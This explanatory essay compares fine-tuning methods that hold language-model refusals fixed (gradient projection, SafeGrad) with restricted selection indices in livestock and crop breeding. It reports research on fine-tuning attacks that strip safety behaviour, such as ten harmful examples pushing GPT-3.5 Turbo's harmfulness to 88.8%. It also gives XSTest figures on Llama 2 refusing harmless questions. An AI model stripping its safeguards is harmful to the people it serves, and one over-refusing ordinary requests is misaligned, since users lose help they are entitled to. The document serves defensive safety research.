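# Fine-tuning that holds safety behaviours fixed, compared with restricted selection indices in breeding

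## Why does training a model for one task change its safety, and what would holding safety fixed mean?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller dataset, usually to make it better at one task, such as solving maths problems or answering a company's customers. It can also change other behaviour unintentionally. A model that refused to help with fraud or malware often refuses less after fine-tuning, even when the new data contains nothing harmful. One family of methods is meant to prevent this by restricting the training update, so that the model learns the task while its refusals stay the same to a first approximation. Animal and plant breeders faced a similar problem much earlier, because selecting parents for one trait tends to change other traits too. They have had the restricted selection index as a tool for this problem since 1959.

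### Weights, losses and gradient steps

A language model is a very large formula that turns a text into probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. The adjustable numbers in the formula are its weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has about 175 billion of them. Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how badly the model does on some examples. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the desired answer. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

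A list of numbers, such as the weights, is a vector and can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The gradient is a vector with the same number of entries that points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. A gradient step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction.

Suppose a model has two weights, its task loss is T = ½(2w₁ + w₂ − 4)², and training starts at w = (1, 1). Then 2w₁ + w₂ is 3, one short of the target of 4, and the loss is 0.5. The gradient is (−2, −1). With a step size (the "learning rate") of 0.1, the update is d = (0.2, 0.1), which changes the weights to (1.2, 1.1) and reduces the loss to 0.125. Real training repeats this many times, computing a new gradient from a small batch of examples at each step.

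Fine-tuning is the same procedure with a different starting point. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) write it as a search for the change in weights that makes the target answers in the new dataset most probable. Their formula has no term for anything outside that dataset, so refusals survive only if the search happens not to disturb them.

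Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many people train a low-rank adapter instead. The weights are stored in matrices, tables of numbers that turn one vector into another. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains only an addition to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers. An adapter of rank 2 (B has two columns and A has two rows) adjusts about 49,000, and Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough for GPT-3. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original. The adapter limits how many directions the update can take, but nothing in its design prevents those directions from affecting safety.

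### How researchers measure safety

Most studies of this problem protect one behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model declines. The harmful score, which some papers call the attack success rate, is the share of its answers that a judge, usually another language model, marks as unsafe. The two may not add up to 100%, because a judge may not mark a garbled answer as unsafe even though it isn't a refusal.

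Qi and colleagues built a test of 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5 using the policy and a rubric. They reported the average grade and the share of answers with the worst grade. Longer training did not always raise this share, and they suggested that overfitted models had become worse at answering harmful questions too. A model can therefore get a low harmfulness score because it answers poorly, even if it is not safe.

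A model can also err by refusing too much. One that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests but is useless. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe questions as contrasts. Three of the researchers sorted the answers by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, where a model declines and then answers anyway. Meta's Llama 2 (the 70-billion-parameter chat version, with its original system prompt) fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model refused almost none of them, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests. Results on either set of questions therefore mean little without results on the other.

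### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

Much of this work started with a 2023 study in which Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on popular datasets that were not designed to do harm. The datasets were Alpaca and Dolly, which contain general instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images. The researchers trained for one pass through the data and used the officially recommended settings for Llama. The table gives the share of answers that received the worst grade.

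| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Deliberate attacks did far more damage. Fine-tuning on ten explicitly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than 20 cents. But the benign result is harder for a company that offers fine-tuning to deal with, because the training data contains no harmful examples to filter out. Mixing refusals into the data helped only partly. With 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples added to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate ended at 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively, still more than three times its starting rate.

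Newer models show the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, and its harmful score rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Part of that rise probably came from the training settings. They made five passes over the data at 2.5 times the learning rate recommended for Llama 2, and Qi and colleagues had already found that higher learning rates, combined with smaller batches, hurt safety more. The damage also went beyond safety, as the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 14 points. When they trained a low-rank adapter on the same 100 examples instead, the harmful score was 2.4%, slightly lower than before fine-tuning. With 5,000 examples, most of the adapter's protection was gone, and the score was 44.8%.

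*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training low-rank adapters on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, also reduces safety substantially, though less than training on harmful data does.

### Why the task and the refusals collide

The simplest explanation is that the same weights produce both task behaviour and safety behaviour. Suppose the two-weight example also has a safety loss, S = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)². At the starting point (1, 1), S is 0.5 and its gradient g is (1, 1). For a small update d, the change in S is approximately the inner product g·d, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The task update d = (0.2, 0.1) gives 1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3. The true rise is 0.345, because the gradient changes along the way. If the update were at right angles to the gradient, the inner product would be zero and the safety loss would barely change.

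Direct conflict between gradients seems to account for some of the harm but not most of it. Guo and colleagues tried to keep a model safe by avoiding such conflict. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely each one's gradient aligned with the gradient from a set of harmful examples, then trained on the 100 that aligned least. The harmful score still reached 52.7%, against 76.2% for 100 random examples. A second ranking method did worse, and on a version of the model with extra safety training, the examples it chose did more damage than random ones. However, the rankings were made before training, so they could not follow the gradients as they changed.

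After benign fine-tuning, the model still appears to recognise which requests are harmful. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) before and after such training. Harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable, but the model's general tendency to comply had grown. That fits the training data, since a set like Alpaca consists of thousands of requests followed by compliance.

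### Three ways to hold safety fixed

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, state the aim as a constrained problem. In the notation of the example, with w for the original weights and d for the total change:

minimise T(w + d) subject to S(w + d) ≤ S(w) + ε

T is the loss on the task data. S is the loss on a safety reference set, which in their case pairs harmful prompts with refusals, so S is low when the model assigns those refusals high probability. The tolerance ε is the largest rise in S that the developer will accept.

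A positive ε allows *bounded worsening*. Setting ε to zero allows *no worsening*, so the safety loss may fall but not rise. Also replacing "≤" with "=" allows *no change*. Read strictly, "no change" applies to each reference prompt separately, because the average loss can stay the same while one refusal turns into compliance and another becomes firmer.

For small updates, these conditions become g·d ≤ ε, g·d ≤ 0 and g·d = 0. The standard way to meet the last one is projection, which removes the part of the update that lies in the direction of g and leaves d − (g·d / g·g) g. In the example, g·d is 0.3 and g·g is 2, so projection subtracts 0.15 from each entry of (0.2, 0.1) and gives (0.05, −0.05). Meeting a tolerance of 0.1 requires subtracting less.

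| Update | d | Task loss | Safety loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (0, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Unrestricted | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.125 | 0.845 |
| Bounded worsening, ε = 0.1 | (0.1, 0) | 0.320 | 0.605 |
| No change | (0.05, −0.05) | 0.451 | 0.500 |

The restriction gives up much of the task improvement here because the two gradients nearly oppose each other. The bounded update also slightly exceeds its tolerance, raising the safety loss by 0.105, because the condition relies on an approximation. Requiring "no worsening" would produce the same update here as requiring "no change". The two requirements differ only when the unrestricted task update would lower the safety loss, in which case only "no worsening" keeps that benefit.

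Whether "no worsening" is a better constraint than "no change" depends on which examples are used to measure S. If the reference set holds only harmful prompts with refusals, a model can lower S by refusing more of everything, and the constraint won't detect that it has stopped answering harmless questions, such as one about Python processes. To account for both harmful answers and needless refusals, the set must also include harmless prompts with helpful answers, or the constraint must require no change in S.

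### The same problem in hens

Hens selected for laying more eggs may come to lay smaller ones, because some of the same genes affect both traits. Semida, Emam and colleagues (2025, *Genetic response and metabolic adaptation to partial-record selection for egg production*) bred an Egyptian strain over four generations in three lines, one selected for egg number, one for egg weight, and one left unselected. In the egg-number line, the average breeding value (the estimated heritable part of a bird's merit) rose by 9.49 eggs for egg number over the first 90 days of laying and fell by 2.23 grams for egg weight. The egg-weight line gained 2.39 grams and lost 1.41 eggs. Both gains were statistically significant but neither loss was, so the experiment illustrates the trade-off without proving it. A breeder who wants more eggs of the same size has a problem like that of a developer who wants to fine-tune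 a model for a task without changing which requests it refuses.

Breeders describe the link between two traits by their covariance. If a hen lays ten more eggs than the flock's average, and her eggs are two grams lighter than average, the product of her two deviations is −20. The covariance is the average of these products over the flock. Dividing it by the product of the two traits' standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. If each trait is written as a vector of deviations, with one entry per hen, the covariance is the inner product of the two vectors divided by the number of hens. Zero covariance means that the vectors are at right angles.

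The changes that selection passes on depend on the *genetic* covariance, which covers only the heritable parts of the traits. The *phenotypic* covariance is calculated from the measured values, which also reflect feed, housing and luck. The two can differ a great deal. Kour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Delineating maternal influence in regulation of variance in major economic traits*, used the pedigrees of a White Leghorn flock in Hyderabad to separate genetic from environmental effects. They estimated a genetic correlation of −0.81 and an environmental correlation of −0.05 between the number of eggs laid up to 72 weeks of age and egg weight at 40 weeks. A breeder who looked only at the measured values would see a much weaker conflict between the two traits than exists genetically. The genetic estimate is uncertain by about 0.19 either way, and *Estimating genetic parameters of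 egg production in three local Tanzanian chicken ecotypes* cites an older estimate for egg number and egg weight in White Leghorns of only −0.20.

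## How does a breeder improve one trait while holding another still?

Breeders cannot observe breeding values, so they have to choose parents using measurements such as body weight, egg counts and records of relatives. A selection index multiplies each measurement by a coefficient and adds up the results, and the breeder keeps the candidates with the highest totals. In a restricted selection index, the coefficients are chosen so that keeping the top candidates should improve one trait in the next generation and leave the average of another unchanged. They are derived as in an ordinary index, with one added condition.

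### The ordinary index

Smith derived the ordinary index for plants in 1936 and Hazel developed it for animals in 1943, so breeders call it the Smith-Hazel index. It uses four lists of numbers, with one entry per trait:

- y, the candidate's measurements, each as a deviation from the population average
- g, the candidate's breeding values, which nobody knows
- w, the economic weights, meaning the profit from one extra unit of each trait (in the previous section w stood for a model's weights)
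- b, the index weights, which the breeder has to find

The candidate's true merit is w′g, the sum of its breeding values, each multiplied by its economic weight. (The mark ′ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a single number.) The index b′y estimates that merit from the measurements.

Two matrices describe the population. P has the phenotypic variances of the traits on its diagonal and their phenotypic covariances elsewhere, and G has the genetic ones. The theory treats each measurement as a breeding value plus an unrelated environmental deviation. The covariance between the measured value of one trait and the breeding value of another is therefore just their genetic covariance, and the average squared error of the index is

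E[(w′g − b′y)²] = w′Gw − 2b′Gw + b′Pb

The first term does not depend on b. Setting the derivative of the other two to zero gives Pb = Gw, and so

b = P⁻¹Gw

where P⁻¹ is the inverse of P, the matrix that undoes multiplication by P. The entries of Gw are the covariances between each measurement and merit. Multiplying by P⁻¹ corrects for overlap, since two closely related measurements carry partly the same information. This is the formula for multiple regression, and Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa (2022), in *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection*, present the index as the best linear prediction of merit. A breeder can't fit the regression in the usual way, though, because merit is never observed. The genetic covariances have to come from the resemblance between relatives.

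The index also predicts how far each trait will move. Let σ = √(b′Pb) be the standard deviation of the index scores. A candidate's expected breeding values rise by Gb/σ² for each extra point of score. If the selected parents average i standard deviations above the population, they are iσ points ahead, and the expected changes in the traits are

i Gb / σ

The selection intensity i depends on the fraction of candidates the breeder keeps. It is 1.755 when the breeder keeps the top tenth of a large population with normally distributed scores. The ranking and the response depend only on the ratios between the index weights. For example, doubling every weight doubles both Gb and σ, which leaves the response unchanged.

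### Kempthorne and Nordskog's restriction

In 1959 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne and the poultry breeder Arne Nordskog added the requirement that some traits not change. Let D be the matrix of the columns of G for the restricted traits. The expected changes in those traits are iD′b/σ, which are zero whenever D′b = 0. The breeder therefore wants the index with the smallest error among those with D′b = 0.

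The standard tool for such a problem is the Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown that acts as a price on breaking the condition. With one multiplier per restricted trait, collected in v, the function to minimise is

b′Pb − 2b′Gw + 2v′D′b

Setting its derivatives to zero gives two equations, Pb + Dv = Gw and D′b = 0. Multiplying the first by P⁻¹ shows that the restricted weights b_R are the ordinary weights b minus a correction:

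b_R = b − P⁻¹Dv

Multiplying this by D′ must give zero, which fixes the multipliers at v = (D′P⁻¹D)⁻¹D′b. Putting them back in gives Kempthorne and Nordskog's index:

b_R = [I − P⁻¹D(D′P⁻¹D)⁻¹D′]b

I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. The matrix in square brackets is a projection. Applying it once produces weights that satisfy the restriction, and applying it again changes nothing. The result is the permitted index closest to the ordinary index, where the distance between two sets of weights is the variance of the difference between the scores they give the same animals. This distance depends on P, so the formula contains P as well as D.

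The multipliers also act as adjustments to the economic weights. The restricted index is identical to an ordinary index in which each restricted trait has its original economic weight minus its multiplier. Raising the original weight raises the multiplier by the same amount, so the original weight does not affect the index. This is convenient when a trait's economic value is hard to state, but it also means that the breeder has accepted an implied weight without choosing it.

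### A worked example

Suppose a pig breeder wants faster growth (trait 1) without a change in backfat (trait 2). The numbers are invented. Both traits have a phenotypic variance of 1, and their phenotypic correlation is 0.3. Both heritabilities are 0.4, which means that breeding values account for 40% of each trait's variance. The genetic correlation is 0.5, so the genetic covariance is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Only growth has an economic value, and

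P = [1, 0.3; 0.3, 1]  G = [0.4, 0.2; 0.2, 0.4]  w = (1, 0)

with semicolons separating the rows of each matrix.

Gw is the first column of G, (0.4, 0.2). The inverse of P is [1, −0.3; −0.3, 1] divided by 0.91. Multiplying P⁻¹ by Gw gives the ordinary index weights, b = (0.374, 0.088). Backfat gets a positive weight, although the breeder puts no value on it, because a fat pig is likely to carry genes for fast growth. The variance of the scores is 0.167, so σ is 0.409. Per unit of selection intensity, growth rises by 0.409 and backfat by 0.269, both in phenotypic standard deviations.

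For the restriction, D is the second column of G, (0.2, 0.4). Then D′b = 0.2 × 0.374 + 0.4 × 0.088 = 0.110. P⁻¹D is (0.088, 0.374) and D′P⁻¹D is 0.167, so the multiplier is 0.110/0.167 = 0.658. The restricted weights are

b_R = (0.374, 0.088) − 0.658 × (0.088, 0.374) = (0.316, −0.158)

The weights on growth and backfat are in the ratio 1 to −0.5, so the expected change in backfat, which is proportional to 0.2 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, is zero. Growth rises by 0.308, about a quarter less than with the ordinary index. If the breeder keeps the top tenth of the pigs, growth rises by 0.54 standard deviations instead of 0.72.

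The restriction can reverse the ranking of two animals. Pig A is two standard deviations above average in both growth and backfat. Pig B is 1.5 above average in growth and 0.5 below average in backfat. On the ordinary index A scores 0.92 and B scores 0.52, but on the restricted index A scores 0.32 and B scores 0.55.

With two traits and one restriction, the condition D′b = 0 allows only one ratio of weights, which depends only on the genetic covariances. If a breeder instead used the phenotypic correlation and subtracted 0.3 of the backfat measurement from the growth measurement, the score would be uncorrelated with measured backfat, but selecting on it would still spread the genes for backfat. The table shows the changes per unit of selection intensity for this and other indices.

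| Index | Weights (growth, backfat) | Change in growth | Change in backfat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth alone | 1, 0 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Ordinary | 1, 0.235 | 0.409 | 0.269 |
| Phenotypic correction | 1, −0.3 | 0.356 | 0.084 |
| Restricted | 1, −0.5 | 0.308 | 0 |
| Equal and opposite changes | 1, −1 | 0.169 | −0.169 |

The restricted index selects parents whose measured backfat is 0.205 standard deviations below the population mean per unit of selection intensity. Their breeding values for backfat are average, so the whole difference is environmental and their offspring will not inherit it. A breeder who checked the restriction by measuring the chosen parents would wrongly conclude that it had overshot.

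### Choosing a change other than zero

Breeders often want two traits to change together in a set proportion. In 1962 Tallis proposed an index for changing traits by chosen amounts, and ten years later Mallard showed that the index was not optimal. Because only the ratios between index weights matter, a breeder can set the proportions between the changes but not their size, which depends on the selection intensity and the amount of genetic variation.

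The corrected condition is D′b = θk. Here k lists the desired changes, D holds the matching columns of G, and θ is a number that the calculation must find. Tallis published the solution in 1985:

b_T = b_R + θP⁻¹D(D′P⁻¹D)⁻¹k

The first part is Kempthorne and Nordskog's index, which holds the traits in k still. The second part moves those traits in the desired proportions as fast as possible, without regard to economic value. θ sets the mixture of the two. The 1962 method in effect fixed θ at 1, so writing the same desired proportions as (2, 1) or (20, 10) would produce different indices.

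By then Harville (1975) had published another solution, and Mallard had suggested how to reach the same goal with Kempthorne and Nordskog's original formula. Itoh and Yamada (1987), in *Comparisons of selection indices achieving predetermined proportional gains*, proved that the three methods give the same index, although they look quite different. The proof uses the set of all index weights b that satisfy D′b = θk for some θ.

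Tallis chose the weights in this set with the smallest error. Harville instead maximised the correlation between the scores and merit, and required the scores to have a variance of 1. That requirement only fixes the scale, because rescaling the weights does not affect the correlation. At the best scale, the error variance is the variance of merit multiplied by one minus the squared correlation. Minimising the error and maximising the correlation therefore rank the candidates in the same order.

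Mallard's method expresses the proportions as weighted sums of trait changes that must equal zero. If trait 1 should fall by two units for every unit that trait 2 rises, the change in trait 1 plus twice the change in trait 2 must be zero. A breeder can treat this sum as a single trait and restrict it. In general, r traits with set proportions give r − 1 of these conditions, which Itoh and Yamada write as C′D′b = 0. They require the rows of C′ to be linearly independent and C′k to be zero. The vectors that C′ maps to zero then form a single line, which contains k. So C′D′b is zero exactly when D′b is a multiple of k, which is the condition that Tallis and Harville used. All three methods therefore find the same optimum over the same set of weights. Mallard gave one way to construct C′, and the proof shows that any other choice meeting the two requirements produces the same index.

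The set includes negative values of θ, which keep the proportions but reverse every direction. Suppose the pig breeder wants backfat to fall and sets no other target. A single trait has no proportion to keep, so every index meets the condition. The calculation then returns the ordinary index with θ = −0.110, and backfat rises. Itoh and Yamada found the same reversal in a poultry example with four traits, where one set of goals gave a usable index and another gave θ = −0.054. They traced the fault to a contradiction between the economic weights and the breeder's targets, and advised checking the sign of θ every time. A breeder who finds it negative should revise the goals or, failing that, drop the economic weights.

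Dropping the economic weights leaves only the second part of Tallis's formula, which is a desired-gains index. If every trait in the index has a target, the formula simplifies to b = G⁻¹k, which Pesek and Baker discussed in 1969. For the pigs, a target of (1, 0) again gives weights in the ratio 1 to −0.5.

A desired-gains index suits a breeder who knows what the next generation should look like but can't put a price on each trait. Yamada (1995) argued in *Are economic selection indices always superior to a desired gains index?* that it may also be more efficient when profit does not rise linearly with the traits. Breeders still use the approach. *Selection index for genetic improvement of beef performance in Huaxi cattle*, for example, describes an index for body weight and milk that starts from the genetic changes the breeder intends.

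A long breeding programme may only partly succeed in keeping a trait stable. *Combining genomic prediction and multi-trait indices through stochastic simulations* compared Pesek and Baker's desired-gains index with the Smith-Hazel index over 30 simulated years of crop breeding. Yields were similar, with medians of about 9.8 and 9.6. Plant height, which was meant to stay fairly stable, ended at about 4.2 with the desired-gains index and 6.0 with the Smith-Hazel index. A third, empirical index kept height lower, at 3.1, but reduced the share of chalky grain the least.

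### Limits instead of fixed values

If a pig breeder would accept a little extra fat, or would welcome less of it, requiring exactly zero change gives up growth for no benefit. Itoh and Yamada (1988), in *Selection indices for desired relative genetic gains with inequality constraints*, extended the desired-gains index to allow targets that set a minimum, a maximum or a range. They found the weights by quadratic programming, which minimises a squared quantity subject to upper and lower limits.

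These are the breeding counterparts of the "no worsening" and "bounded worsening" conditions for safety. In the pig example, if backfat may rise by no more than a quarter as much as growth, the best weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.286, and growth rises by 0.359 and backfat by 0.090. That recovers about half of the growth lost to the full restriction. If the breeder instead requires only that backfat not fall, the limit has no effect, because the ordinary index already raises it.

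### Using relatives and DNA

The classical index suits candidates that all have the same kinds of measurements and have lived in similar conditions. In a real herd, some animals have no records of their own, and others come from better farms or better years. Best linear unbiased prediction, or BLUP, deals with this by estimating the environmental effects and every animal's breeding values together, using the pedigree to share information between relatives. In 1976, Quaas and Henderson added restrictions to BLUP by requiring the predictions to have zero covariance with the true breeding values of the restricted traits.

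Satoh (2019), in *Evaluation criterion for response to selection with constraint*, worked out what this procedure would estimate if the records were perfect. The answer is again a projection, this time of the breeding values u:

u_R = [I − GC(C′GC)⁻¹C′]u

where C marks the restricted traits (it is not the matrix in Itoh and Yamada's proof, though it can also hold proportions). For the pigs, the restricted breeding value for growth is the ordinary one minus half the breeding value for backfat, and the restricted value for backfat is zero. What remains is the part of the genetic merit for growth that is unrelated to backfat.

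The restriction has to be part of the prediction. Satoh points out that predicting both breeding values in the ordinary way and then subtracting half of one from the other differs from restricted BLUP when records are imperfect. In the pig example, this shortcut produces an index with weights in the ratio 1 to −0.3, the same as the phenotypic correction in the table, and backfat still rises by 0.084.

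Genomic selection replaces many of the measurements with DNA. Breeders measure and genotype a training population, estimate the effect of each genetic marker, and use those estimates to predict breeding values for candidates they have only genotyped. Because the inputs to the index are already predicted breeding values, the best unrestricted index weights each one by the economic value of its trait. *Efficiency of a Constrained Linear Genomic Selection Index* (Cerón-Rojas and Crossa, 2019) applied the restricted version to maize and found that it could achieve less per round of selection than an index of field measurements but more per year, because each round takes less time.

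In one of their two maize populations, they required grain yield to rise by 0.5 tonnes per hectare for every centimetre that plant height fell. They left ear height and days to flowering unrestricted and gave both, like plant height, a negative economic weight. The table shows the expected changes per round, calculated from estimated covariances and averaged over three rounds.

| Trait | No restriction | Yield and height in proportion |
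| --- | --- | --- |
| Grain yield (tonnes per hectare) | +0.21 | +0.67 |
| Plant height (cm) | −5.38 | −1.35 |
| Ear height (cm) | −5.84 | −3.72 |
| Days to flowering | −0.12 | +0.65 |
| Total economic value | 4.52 | 4.24 |

The restriction more than tripled the expected gain in yield but lowered total value by 6%. It also turned a slight fall in days to flowering into an unwanted rise. A restricted index controls the traits the breeder names, but the changes it prevents in them can reappear in unrestricted traits.

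### What the zero depends on

The expected change in a restricted trait is exactly zero only under assumptions that real populations meet roughly at best. Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa list most of these assumptions in their 2022 review.

- The breeder knows G and P. In practice both are estimates, and an index with a wrong G holds the wrong combination of traits still. In a simulation by Ieiri and colleagues that Satoh reanalysed, the target was a fall of 2 units in one trait for each unit of gain in another. Restricted BLUP achieved 2.1 to 1 with the correct genetic correlation, but 3.3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 with two wrong ones.
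- Inheritance is additive. Each gene variant adds a fixed amount to a trait, whatever other variants the animal carries, so offspring average midway between their parents' breeding values. Genes also interact, but in populations without inbreeding the effects of those interactions do not pass to offspring in the same way. Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa cite a study in which allowing for one common kind of interaction improved the response to selection by less than 1.5%.
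- Breeding values rise or fall in a straight line with the index score. This is true if measurements and breeding values are jointly normally distributed. Without it, zero covariance is not enough. If the pigs with very high and very low scores both carried more genes for fat than those in the middle, the covariance between score and fat could be zero, yet the top-scoring parents would still pass on extra fat.
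- The restriction applies to the expected mean. Some offspring will be fatter than their parents' generation and some leaner, and the index sets no limit on how many end up beyond any given thickness. In a small herd, chance can also move the average.
- The calculation covers one generation at a time. It assumes that the breeder selects once in each animal's life, rejects every candidate below the cut-off, gives the chosen parents equal chances to breed, and does not mix generations. Selection also changes the genetic variances and covariances, so the breeder has to estimate them again and recompute the weights for the next round.

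## How do gradient-projection methods keep a training step from changing safety?

Gradient-projection methods compute a gradient for the behaviour they protect and remove the part of the training step that would change that behaviour. They do this at every one of the hundreds or thousands of small steps in fine-tuning, whereas a breeder applies a restriction once per generation, when choosing parents.

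### Projecting a step

As in the first section, let w be the model's weights, d the update, S the safety loss and g the gradient of S. The safety loss after the update is

S(w + d) = S(w) + g·d + ½d′Hd + …

where the matrix H describes how the loss curves. Making d ten times smaller makes g·d ten times smaller and the curvature term a hundred times smaller, so g·d dominates when the step is small enough, unless it is zero. Projection methods set it to zero and ignore the remaining terms.

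With one protected gradient g, the result is the projected update from the first section, d − (g·d / g·g) g. In plain gradient descent, d is −ηt, where t is the task gradient and η is the learning rate, so projecting t and then multiplying by −η gives the same update as projecting d.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* that the projected gradient gives the best permitted direction. The training gradient t is the sum of a part p along the protected gradients and a part q at right angles to them. Any permitted direction v has p·v = 0, so only q·v affects the training loss. For a given length of v, q·v is lowest when v points opposite to q.

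If c is the cosine of the angle between t and g, the projected step keeps a fraction 1 − c² of the original step's first-order improvement on the task. In the two-weight example, c is −0.95, so only about a tenth of the improvement remains. If c were −0.16, more than 97% would remain.

When there are several protected gradients, removing the update's component along each one in turn works only if the gradients are at right angles to each other. Suppose a model has three weights, the protected gradients are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the update is (0.2, 0.1, 0). Removing the component along the first gradient gives (0.05, −0.05, 0). Then removing the component along the second gives (0.05, −0.025, 0.025), which is no longer at right angles to the first gradient.

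The remedy is to build an orthonormal basis, a set of vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another that span the same directions. The Gram-Schmidt procedure scales the first gradient to length 1 and calls it u₁. It then subtracts from the second gradient the part along u₁, which leaves (−0.5, 0.5, 1), and scales that to length 1 to get u₂. The projected update is

d − (u₁·d)u₁ − (u₂·d)u₂

or d − UU′d, with the basis vectors as the columns of U. Here it is (0.033, −0.033, 0.033), which is at right angles to both gradients. Each independent gradient uses up one dimension. Two of them would leave a two-weight model with no permitted update at all, but a language model with millions of trainable weights can spare a few hundred.

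The guarantee is weaker in most fine-tuning because it doesn't use plain gradient descent. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps a running average of past gradients and divides each entry by its typical size, so its first step moves every weight by about the same distance. Suppose g is (1, 2) and the projected task gradient is (2, −1), which is at right angles to g. Adam's first step is proportional to (−1, 1), whose inner product with g is not zero. A developer who wants the inner product to be exactly zero has to project the optimiser's final update instead of the gradient.

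### From forgetting to safety

The idea comes from continual learning, where a model learns tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced GEM, which stores some examples from each old task k and computes their gradient g_k at every step. GEM requires t, the gradient used for the update, to satisfy t·g_k ≥ 0 for every old task. Training moves the weights against t, so to first order the losses on old tasks can fall but not rise. If the new task's gradient breaks any of these conditions, GEM replaces it with the nearest vector that meets them all. Finding that vector is a quadratic programme with one variable per old task, so a network with 1.1 million weights and 20 tasks needs only about 20 variables.

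Allowing performance on earlier tasks to improve helped in one test of GEM, in which a network learned to read handwritten digits rotated by 20 different angles. After one pass through each task, ordinary training had lowered accuracy on earlier tasks by an average of 8 points, while GEM had raised it by 5. After five passes per task, accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 40 points with ordinary training and 2 points with GEM.

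Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, instead required no change, and applied this to the network's outputs rather than its losses. The gradient of the loss is the gradient of the outputs multiplied by the prediction error, so it almost vanishes on examples the network already gets right and is little guide to what the network could forget. They therefore stored the gradient of the correct answer's score for 200 examples per task and removed all of those directions from later updates, whether the change would have raised or lowered the score.

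The protection was only partial. After training on five versions of the digit task, each with its pixels scrambled differently, accuracy on the first version was 79.5%, compared with 60.6% for ordinary training and 93.2% for training on all the data together. Farajtabar and colleagues computed the protected gradients once, at the end of each task, and found that large learning rates made the method worse.

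*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced PCGrad, a method for learning several tasks at once. When two tasks' gradients conflict, meaning the cosine between them is negative, PCGrad projects each onto the plane at right angles to the other and adds the results. Otherwise it leaves them unchanged. Yu and colleagues expected conflict to cause trouble when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves strongly. They did not regard conflict alone as harmful, since following the average gradient should still lower the total loss. With three or more tasks, PCGrad projects each gradient away from the others one at a time in random order, so a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed.

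### SafeGrad step by step

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, used PCGrad's formula to protect safety. They had in mind a company that fine-tunes its model on customers' data, some of which may be malicious. The company also has a small safety reference set of its own. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the task gradient t on a batch of the customer's data.
2. Compute the safety gradient g on a batch of safety examples.
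3. If t·g is negative, replace t with t − (t·g / g·g) g. Otherwise keep t.
4. Add ρg, where ρ is a weight that is normally 1, and take a step against the total.

PCGrad would also have corrected g. The table shows each rule applied to the two-weight example, where t is (−2, −1), g is (1, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Rule | Total gradient | Task loss | Safety loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
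| No step | | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Add t and g | (−1, 0) | 0.320 | 0.605 |
| Projected t only | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.451 | 0.500 |
| PCGrad | (−0.7, 0.9) | 0.451 | 0.480 |
| SafeGrad's rule | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.781 | 0.320 |

The third part of the step is a restriction, but the fourth is extra safety training. In this example, the fourth part greatly lowers the safety loss but leaves the task loss higher than it was before the step.

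SafeGrad also replaces the usual safety loss. On each safety example it compares the original model's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), p₀, with the current model's, p, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p₀ log(p₀ / p)

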